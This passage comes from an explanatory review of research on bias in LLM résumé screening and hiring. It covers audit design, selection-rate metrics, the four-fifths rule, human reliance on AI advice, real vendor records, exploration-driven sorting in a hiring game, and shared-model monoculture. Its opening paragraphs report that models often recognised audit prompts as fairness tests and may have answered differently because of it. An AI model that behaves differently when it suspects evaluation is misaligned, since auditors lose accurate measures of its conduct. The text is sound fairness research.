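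Recognition may not explain this difference, because an equal split is the natural answer to identical requests whether or not anyone suspects a test. The ties that Vohra and Ravikiran found for hobbies and neighbourhoods are consistent with this, although the models usually took those applications for fairness tests too. Identical text and recognition always occurred together, so the study can't show which caused the ties. There was no significant demographic gap in the disguised hiring audit.

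In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) varied the wording of prompts in which six open models predicted the pronoun for a person with a moustache, long hair or another physical trait. Some prompts included an explicit question, some mentioned gendered pronouns, and some did both. For most of the models, these changes shifted about half of the probability between "he", "she" and "they", typically from "he" towards "they". Gao and Kreiss call this a "testing mode" but don't claim that it is a distinct state inside the model. Asking for a "gendered pronoun" also changes the question, so some of the shift has nothing to do with recognising a test.

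Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black and female candidates when the prompt included company details. This complicates the idea that models have a hidden prejudice like that of human employers. If company details make a prompt look less like a test, that prejudice should have appeared in the models' decisions.

Disguising an audit makes it less precise, because differences in quality between candidates add noise. Vohra and Ravikiran's first estimate of the Black-White difference in disguised hiring rankings had a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.20 places. They needed another 12,000 ranked candidates to narrow the interval enough for their equivalence test.

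### From scores to interviews

A difference in scores affects applicants only when an employer sets a pass mark or fills a fixed number of places. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) studied this kind of selection in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* Ten open models scored résumés for four jobs. The researchers then repeatedly drew pools of eight candidates, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups, and selected only the highest-scoring candidate from each pool.

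The gap in average scores correlated at 0.13 with the gap in who got the place, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship. In a second task, essay grading, the correlation was 0.89. The essay scores were spread fairly evenly, while the résumé scores bunched near the top with a long tail of low ones. A few very low scores can pull down a group's average without affecting who comes first.

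Suppose four candidates from group A score 80, 80, 80 and 40, and four from group B score 72, 72, 72 and 64. Both groups average 70, so the average gap is zero, but group A takes the first three places. Cyberey and colleagues recommend the rank-biserial correlation, which compares every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other. Group A wins 12 of the 16 comparisons and loses 4, so the measure is (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5 in group A's favour. On the résumés, this measure had a correlation of 0.86 with the gap between groups in who got the place.

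The average gap could also mislead an employer choosing between models, because it often ranked the more biased ones as fairer. The rank-biserial measure is better, but neither measure accounts for the number of places. If there is only one place, a group with one outstanding candidate and three who come last wins it despite losing most of the pairwise comparisons. Applying the employer's actual quota to the scores is safer than relying on either measure.

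Even when two groups' scores have the same spread, the consequences can be very different depending on how many people are selected. Suppose the groups are equally large and their scores are normally distributed, but one group's average is 0.1 standard deviations lower. The employer selects the highest scorers regardless of group.

| Share selected | Rate, higher-scoring group | Rate, lower-scoring group | Gap (points) | Ratio of rates |
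|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 4.0 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 21.4% | 18.6% | 2.8 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 1.13% | 0.87% | 0.27 | 0.77 |

The four-fifths rule, often used in the US to screen for adverse impact, divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The scores in the example pass when the employer selects 5% of applicants and fail when it selects 1%, crossing the threshold at about 3%. As the employer becomes more selective, the ratio gets worse but the gap in percentage points shrinks, so an auditor who reported only the gap would think the most selective employer was the fairest.

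A small difference in average ratings can matter when few candidates are selected. Rozado found that when models rated CVs one at a time, women had an advantage of only 0.09 standard deviations. If scores were normally distributed and 1% of candidates were selected, that advantage would put men's selection rate at about 79% of women's. His ratings ran only from 1 to 10, so the real figure would depend on how they clustered near the pass mark.

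A low ratio is not enough on its own. As Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the difference must also be statistically significant. If s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together, the test requires

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

to be at least 1.96. In the last row of the table, that would take about 10,800 applicants in each group. A vacancy with a few hundred applicants could easily have a ratio below 0.8 by chance, and could just as easily hide a real difference.

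The rule's official standing is also in doubt because it belongs to decades-old guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, plans to withdraw. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to National Law Review, the official timetable projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

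### When a person makes the final choice

Vendors can reply, as Workday does, that recruiters decide whom to reject. That would protect applicants if recruiters noticed biased advice and corrected it.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online, who made 1,526 usable decisions about candidates for 16 jobs. Each decision involved five men. Four had similarly strong work histories, and of these two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Choosing three of the four qualified men meant taking two from one group and one from the other, so the researchers counted how often White candidates were the majority of those chosen.

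Participants first decided without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations. Some recommendations were balanced, some backed only one racial group, and others were moderately biased. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar résumés, and in some cases reversed it to favour the other group.

For high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner, White candidates were the majority in 49% of decisions, both without advice and with balanced advice. When the AI moderately favoured White candidates, the figure rose to 75%, close to the AI's own rate of 74%. The figure was 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and 9% when it recommended none.

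These percentages measure how often one group made up the majority of those selected, not each applicant's chance of an interview. When 75% of decisions had a White majority, each qualified White candidate had an 87.5% chance of selection, and each of the other qualified candidates had a 62.5% chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.71, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, even though people made every final choice.

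The AI influenced even participants who doubted its advice. When it recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, people who rated its advice as poor still chose a White majority about 45 percentage points less often than people did without advice. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task shifted some choices away from stereotypes by about 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

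The experiment probably exaggerates how closely recruiters would follow such advice. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and it never recommended the unqualified candidate. The study therefore didn't test whether people resist plainly bad advice. The participants also treated the groups equally when they had no AI, unlike the employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. Many of the résumés named a racial student organisation, which may have made participants careful.

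People sometimes depart from a ranking. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on smaller applicant pools in which candidates from the bottom half of the ranking made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. The studies they cite on the final outcome conflict. In some, following an algorithm's advice led employers to better or less conventional candidates, but in another, people who used an algorithm discriminated more than people deciding alone. An audit of the model can't determine which will happen at a particular employer, so researchers have to compare recruiters' decisions with and without the tool.

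### Four million real applications

Records from hiring systems in use show what happens across many jobs and employers, but vendors rarely release them. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from the vendor pymetrics under an agreement that did not let the company edit or veto the research. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

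The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. In the analysis, a score above 0.5 out of 1 counts as a recommendation. Because these models were not LLMs reading résumés, the size of the gaps can't be carried over to LLM evaluators, but any screening tool that serves many jobs can raise the same measurement problems.

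Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black rate was 0.90 of the White rate, which is above the four-fifths threshold in US guidelines, but the guidelines apply that test to each job. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 5.3% of 883. The affected positions received 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended both groups for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications.

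An average across positions can easily hide large disparities at a few of them. Suppose four positions attract equal numbers of Black and White applicants. At the first, 60% of the White applicants and 42% of the Black applicants are recommended, while at the other three, the rate is 60% for both groups. The ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the White rate is 0.70 at the first position but 0.925 overall. The average can hide even more when positions favour different groups, because the disparities offset each other, as they did across occupations in the PNAS study of gender.

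Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants. The true total may still be higher than they report, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 did. Adverse impact doesn't prove illegal discrimination, since an employer may be able to justify the selection method, and the records contain no independent measure of who would have done the job well.

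These results matter for how auditors combine data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an example in the official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to merge applications to several employers, which could hide a problem at one of them. Roy and colleagues similarly recommend that hiring teams calibrate LLM screeners for their own jobs, possibly with small pilot studies.

The records also cover each person's applications to different positions, which an audit of single decisions can't do. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. On average, the software rejected 41.8% of applications. If each position had rejected people independently at that rate, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rejection rate for each position and also found more repeated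 rejection than independent decisions would produce.

A single-prompt test leaves out the links between a person's applications. For example, pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, and 42 models served more than one employer. Someone who applied to two employers that shared a model during that period had only one chance, because the same model scored the same results.

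To see whether applying more widely would help, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 real applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant would have received at least 52 recommendations, but real applicants don't apply for every job. The researchers therefore limited each person to models that had applicants in common with the models that person had actually faced. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

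It is less certain how much of this comes from sharing a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with a field experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which rejections by different firms closely matched the pattern expected from independent decisions. But Kline and colleagues made their invented applicants about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Separate human recruiters would also repeatedly reject a weak candidate, and without a measure of applicants' quality, researchers can't use the records to separate the effect of weak applications from that of the shared software.

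## What can a crude simulation still reveal?

A simulation can imitate real recruiters poorly and still provide useful evidence. Suppose someone believes that all groups will end up in similar jobs if applicants are equally able and the employer starts without prejudice. A single simulation that meets both conditions and still sorts the groups into different jobs would refute that belief. The simulation doesn't need a realistic callback rate, because the belief isn't about callback rates.

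This defence of low-fidelity studies works only for some claims, because different claims require the simulation to resemble the target in different ways.

| Claim | Example | What the simulation must share with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Unequal treatment can arise without prejudice | Only the conditions that the claim names |
| Direction | Recruiters favour White names | The sign of the gap |
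| Mechanism | Employers sort groups because they stick with early successes | The supposed cause and the way it acts |
| Size | The gap is 2 percentage points | The size of the gap, unless human decisions correct it |

A crude simulation can support a claim that an effect is possible, or that a particular mechanism produces it, even if the simulation is useless for estimating the effect's size. Claims about possibility are easy to support, so they are only interesting when people had assumed the effect was impossible. To support a claim about mechanism, a researcher shows that the cause produces the effect in the simulation, then finds separate evidence that the cause is present in the real process. This goes further than using a model to choose questions for a human study, because the simulation is part of the evidence.

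The mechanism may be a structural tension, a conflict between goals that comes from the decision problem itself and not from the details of one evaluator. For example, an employer who wants the safest hire today but also wants to learn about unfamiliar applicants has to trade one goal against the other, whether a person or a program makes the choice.

### A hiring game with four equal groups

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompt LLMs to act as hiring consultants in the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each model fills 40 vacancies one at a time. Every vacancy has one applicant from each village, and the only information about each applicant is their village.

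After each choice, the model is told whether the person suited the job, and earns one point or none. The game takes place in one conversation, so the model has access to earlier results. The model isn't told that every applicant has a 0.9 chance of success in every job, regardless of village. Because the chances are equal, any strategy earns 36 points on average.

The 20 occupations fall into four classes, according to whether people see them as high or low in competence, and high or low in warmth. Doctors are seen as high on both and janitors as low on both. Lawyers are seen as competent but cold, and childcare aides as warm but less competent.

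To measure sorting, Wu and colleagues use a stratification index. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's hires that fall in each job class, the spread of its jobs is the entropy

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

and the index is 2 minus the average of H over the four groups. A group with a quarter of its hires in each class has an H of 2 bits, so an even spread for every group gives an index of 0. A group with all its hires in one class has an H of 0, so complete sorting gives an index of 2. If a group gets ten jobs, seven in one class, two in another and one in a third, H is 1.16 and the group's contribution is 0.84.

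That is the average for people who played the same game. The last column of the table gives a way to split one group's jobs that would produce roughly the same score.

| Who chose | Stratification index (bits) | A split with about that score |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 50%, 20%, 20%, 10% |
| People | 0.84 | 70%, 20%, 10%, 0% |
| Frontier LLMs of 2025, on average | 1.39 | 85%, 15%, 0%, 0% |
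| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 | 97.5%, 2.5%, 0%, 0% |

Random assignment scores above zero because ten random hires rarely fall evenly into four classes. A researcher who compared the models with zero instead of 0.25 would count some of this chance unevenness as bias.

The index measures which kinds of work a group gets, not how much. If a model hired a Tufa for every vacancy, the Tufas' jobs would be perfectly spread across the kinds of work, and the other three groups would have no jobs. A study of exclusion from work would need a different measure.

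### How early success turns into sorting

The explanation comes from psychology. Bai et al. (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, worked it out with simulated agents that have no prejudice and perfect memory. An agent that has seen s successes and f failures from a group estimates the group's chance of success as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The agent starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each of the four groups. If it tries a Tufa and succeeds, its estimate for Tufas rises to 0.67, and a second success raises it to 0.75. Its estimates for the other groups stay at 0.5 because it has learned nothing about them. To the agent, trying a Weki now seems to reduce the chance of a good hire, although it would make no difference.

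So the tension exists only for someone who doesn't know that the groups are equal. That person can repeat what worked, or give the other groups a chance to prove themselves, which seems to mean accepting a worse result today.

A simplified model of a manager shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose she keeps a separate record for each job class and drops a group only when its failures outnumber its successes. With a success rate of 0.9, the chance that she ever drops the first group she tries is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%. The other 89% of the time, the group she happened to try first keeps that class of job permanently. With a success rate of 0.1, she would drop the first group after a single hire 90% of the time.

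The agents in the 2022 study were less fixed in their choices, since they chose each group with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. They still concentrated on one group and underestimated the rest. People did the same in a simpler version of the game that had business partners instead of jobs. On average, they chose their favourite group 22 times out of 40 and their least favourite five times. They then estimated the two groups' success rates at 86% and 42%, although the true rate was 90% for both.

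In a second experiment, some participants only watched the choices and results of an earlier player. Their impressions of the groups were at least as unequal as those of people who chose for themselves. Seeing a lopsided sample was therefore enough to produce the bias, even without control over the choices.

*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) added the 20 jobs, which let people generalise from one job to another. Someone who had a good experience with a Reku custodian might then choose Rekus as cashiers and dishwashers. Some participants made their own choices, while others watched a mayor choose at random. Those who made their own choices sorted the groups more than the mayor's random choices did, and they came to see larger differences in the groups' competence and trustworthiness than those who watched.

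To test whether the apparent downside of exploring caused the sorting, Bai and colleagues changed it in three ways in a further experiment with 807 people. One version paid a bonus for variety, one lowered the success rate, and one made two of the groups unavailable most of the time. All three made choices more even, raising their entropy by 0.39, 0.40 and 0.32 respectively. In the main experiment, people's own choices had 0.48 less entropy than random ones, so each change removed a large part of the sorting. People's impressions of the groups also became more alike, though this effect was weaker.

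### What rewarding diversity changed in the models

Wu and colleagues offered their models a similar bonus. Each hire earned an extra 1 / (1 + n) points, where n is the number of earlier hires from the same group in that class of jobs. The first Tufa hired in a class of jobs therefore added 1 point, the second 0.5 and the third 0.33.

With ten vacancies in a class, hiring the same group every time earns a bonus of 2.9 points. Splitting the hires three, three, two and two among the four groups earns 6.7. Over all four classes, varied hiring adds about 15 points to the 36 that any strategy earns from successful hires.

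The models responded strongly to the bonus. Almost all of them scored below both the random baseline of 0.25 and people who received the same bonus, although Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to sort. A deliberately even allocation can score lower than a random one because random allocations are often uneven by chance. Asking the models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, helped some models but was much less effective overall.

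This is good evidence that an employer can change the outcome by changing the goal. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the bonus directly rewards the even spread that the index measures. A model could earn the bonus by following instructions, regardless of what caused the earlier sorting.

Lowering the success rate is a better test because it changes neither the instructions nor the goal. With a success rate of 0.1, the models sorted less, which fits the explanation. For Llama 4 Maverick, the index was 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first. But only two combinations of model and prompt fell below the random baseline, so early success probably explains much, though not all, of the sorting.

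The bonus for variety can also reduce the number of successful hires if the groups really differ, as it did when Wu and colleagues secretly made each group suited to a different class of jobs. In the original game, treating the groups equally loses no successful hires, but the employer doesn't know that. The game can't show whether the same is true of a real job, because that depends on the applicants.

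### Does the effect belong to the problem or to the model?

If the decision problem itself causes the sorting, evaluators that are built differently should also sort equal groups. The simple agents, human players and leading LLMs of 2025 all did. The results from the agents and people matter most because LLMs' errors are not independent, so several LLMs that agree may share a quirk. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

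Only one evaluator, the older Claude 3 Haiku, did not show the sorting, with an index slightly below the random baseline. Claude Sonnet 4 had an index of 1.79 when it answered directly, more than eight times Haiku's. The sorting happens with evaluators that learn from results and try to repeat them, and newer and larger models in each family did this more. The same models tend to score better on BBQ, a widely used benchmark that tests for stereotypes one question at a time, so a good BBQ score could give an employer false confidence.

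The effect could also come from associations the models already had, such as one between the name Tufa and doctors, rather than from anything they learned in the game. Wu and colleagues therefore measured how much a group's jobs changed from one run to the next, on a scale where 0 means no change. The models averaged 0.52 and people averaged 0.47, which the researchers take as evidence that each run produced its own arbitrary pattern.

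The comparison with people is too generous to some models. An evaluator that confined each group to one class, and picked the classes anew in each run, would score about 0.75. If a model's pattern is arbitrary, its score should be closer to 0.75 the more strongly it sorts. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted almost completely when it answered directly but scored only 0.30, so it must often have given the same groups the same jobs across runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60, which fits the early-success explanation much better.

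Another check gave models each vacancy in a separate conversation, so they had no results to learn from. Wu and colleagues pooled 400 such choices for each model and found indices below 0.25, the chance baseline for games of 40 hires. But 400 independent random choices would produce an index of only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 and Qwen 2.5 72B 0.19 when answering directly, so the check doesn't rule out prior associations for them. Most models scored well under 0.1 when they reasoned first.

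When Wu and colleagues used White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, with jobs stereotypically associated with each group, GPT-4o and Gemini still sorted applicants heavily by group. But the patterns changed much less between runs, with scores from 0.14 to 0.30. The models were mostly repeating stereotypes they had already learned, so this version is poor evidence for the new mechanism.

### Did the researchers build the result in?

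A sceptic can object that the game leaves the model little choice but to judge applicants by village. According to the prompt, jobs may require different kinds of skills, but the applicants differ only in their village. Any pattern the model finds among them must therefore be based on village.

Wu and colleagues tested this in another setting, where the model placed refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities. Without other information, the average index was 1.13. Adding the refugees' age and education reduced it by 0.70. Even hair colour and the shape of a tattoo reduced it by 0.42, though neither was relevant to success. Some models may have sorted people by education instead, which would look like progress on an index that measures only ethnicity.

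The objection is therefore partly right. The game shows that sorting can arise when group membership is the main thing an evaluator knows. A real résumé contains far more, so the effect should usually be weaker in practice, unless the evaluator relies on something closely linked to a group. The effect doesn't depend on the points or the story about Toma City, since it also appeared in the refugee setting, which had neither.

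The index depends too much on the set-up to predict how much a real employer would sort. LLMs scored about 65% higher than people in this game, but that doesn't mean LLM recruiters would segregate a workforce 65% more than human ones. When Wu and colleagues gave each job a success rate based on GPT-4o's own estimate of how many people could do it, from 6% to 87%, GPT-4o's index was 0.82 with direct answers and 0.60 with reasoning. The ranking of people and models could also change with the set-up.

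Another result from the study depends more on the game than on the models. Wu and colleagues gave each group a different success rate in each class of jobs, from 0.75 to 0.9, and asked two models afterwards which group was best at a job. The models were right 26.3% of the time after 40 rounds, barely better than guessing. But there are 16 combinations of group and job class, so even a player that spread its hires evenly would see only two or three for each, too few to reliably distinguish a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.85. Without an ideal or human player for comparison, we can't conclude from this result that the models explored badly.

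### Does a real employer have the same problem?

The supposed cause has three parts. The employer sees results only for the people it hires, uses those results to judge similar applicants, and lets them guide later choices. The first part is true of almost every employer, but the other two are not true of an LLM evaluator that reads each résumé in a new conversation and never learns who did well. They could be true of an agent that keeps notes on past hires, or of a company that regularly retrains its screening software on those hires. Results would also arrive months later, not immediately as in the game.

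*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites some evidence from real hiring data, a study by Li and colleagues that used interview and hiring records from a large American company. An algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates it was uncertain about selected a more diverse group than algorithms that took the candidates with the highest estimated quality. The toy game predicts this result, which here comes from data that include much more than the applicant's group.

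### Many employers, similar models

A second structural claim is that if employers across a labour market all use similar models, the same people may be rejected everywhere, whereas different screeners would give them another chance. Records of four million real applications show more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce, but they don't show whether shared software or weak applications caused the excess. In a simulation, researchers can change the software while keeping the applicants the same.

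Kim and colleagues had 20 LLMs rate 60 résumés for each of 30 jobs. They then imagined employers filling the same kind of job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If 20 employers chose independently at random, an applicant would have a 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, chance of getting no interview. With a different LLM at each employer, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If every employer used the same LLM, 75% would get none, because the employers would all interview the same people.

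Some of this exclusion may again reflect weak applications, as Kim and colleagues accept. The study lacks the relevant baseline, which is how often independent human recruiters reject the same person.

They did try to separate shared errors from shared good judgement. They rated 450 of the pairs by hand, subtracted the human rating from each model's rating, and found that the differences correlated at about 0.65 between models. That figure is also too high, because the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings. If a person underrates a résumé, both models appear to overrate it. If the human ratings contained as much error as the models' ratings, two models with independent errors would still show a correlation of 0.5. The multiple-choice results are more convincing, because those questions have correct answers.

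### Who is excluded when models agree?

In *Monocultural Biases* (September 2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona asked whether some groups suffer more from this agreement. They tested ten small and mid-sized open models, each before and after post-training. In each of 760 contests across 76 occupations, the models chose between two invented candidates for a job. One candidate appeared in eight versions that differed in race, sex and age, with age signaled by graduation year. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them less than half the time.

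The models excluded 5.6% of candidates before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. If each model had favoured one of the two candidates at random, they would have excluded about 1%. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about who was better qualified. Post-trained models also gave more weight to skills, job titles and degrees, so some of the extra exclusion is a side effect of better screening.

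Differences between groups are harder to justify in this way, since the versions had the same qualifications. After post-training, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% for the least affected group to 21.7% for the most affected. Age mattered most, with the models excluding an average of 20.1% of candidates over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35.

Whether post-training made this inequality worse depends on the measure. The gap in exclusion rates between the most and least excluded groups widened from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of those rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Bone and colleagues emphasise the wider gap, which is the better guide to how many additional people lose out.

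Their test also provides the comparison missing from Gao and colleagues' explanation of why newer models favour Black names. On average, post-training shifted decisions slightly towards Black candidates, but the shift is close to zero without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, where post-training removed a penalty of about 7 percentage points. So post-training can remove a bias against Black applicants, but these results don't show that it generally makes models favour them. Post-training shifted decisions against older candidates more consistently, in eight of the ten models.

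"Excluded" has a narrow meaning here. All ten models compared each candidate with the same single rival, whereas a real applicant meets different rivals at different employers and might beat some of them. The 17.3% therefore measures agreement on one comparison and doesn't forecast how many people would be unemployed.

### Would shared models leave more people without work?

Hedden and Raghavan argue that more people wouldn't be left without work if employers shared an algorithm. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people remain without work whomever employers choose. Suppose two employers, each with one job to fill, share an algorithm that ranks Ann first, Ben second and Cara third. One employer hires Ann, and the other then hires Ben, even though the first employer rejected him. If the employers used different algorithms, one of the three would still not get a job.

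The simulation by Kim and colleagues supports this reply. In a second version, 30 employers had one vacancy each, and each of the 60 applicants could accept only one offer. Half the applicants found work under every arrangement. Those hired were more likely to get an employer they preferred when all employers used the same model, because a highly ranked applicant could choose among many offers. The harm in the first version therefore depended on counting interviews without limiting the number of jobs.

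Employers were less likely to hire the applicants with the best human ratings when they all used the same randomly chosen model than under the other LLM arrangements. They did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies, even though those models made similar errors.

If the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people lose out, but it can change who they are. Hedden and Raghavan point out that sharing can make it more or less likely that a whole group loses out, depending on the biases of the available algorithms. All ten of the post-trained models that Bone and colleagues tested favoured younger candidates, so older applicants would still be at a disadvantage if employers used different models from the ten. More variety helps only if the biases differ, as they did among the human-run companies that Kline and colleagues tested.

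Hedden and Raghavan find the objection from Toma City the most compelling one against shared algorithms. A shared system may give up on a good candidate after a few unlucky results, and then nobody else gives that person a chance. They prove that when everyone takes the option with the best record so far, separate systems are more likely than one system with a shared record to find the better of two options in the long run.

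Hiring differs from that model because two employers can't hire the same person, so some have to try candidates further down the list. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Employers who started with separate information still chose better than employers who started with the same information, and the results identified the best candidates more accurately.

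But the separate employers started with more evidence between them, because each had its own sample of every candidate's performance. When Hedden and Raghavan pooled all those samples in one shared system, it chose better than the separate employers did and identified the best candidates about as well. In this simulation, the advantage of separate systems therefore came largely from the extra information rather than from separation itself. A real shared system would have that information only if someone collected it from every employer, which Hedden and Raghavan admit may not be practical.
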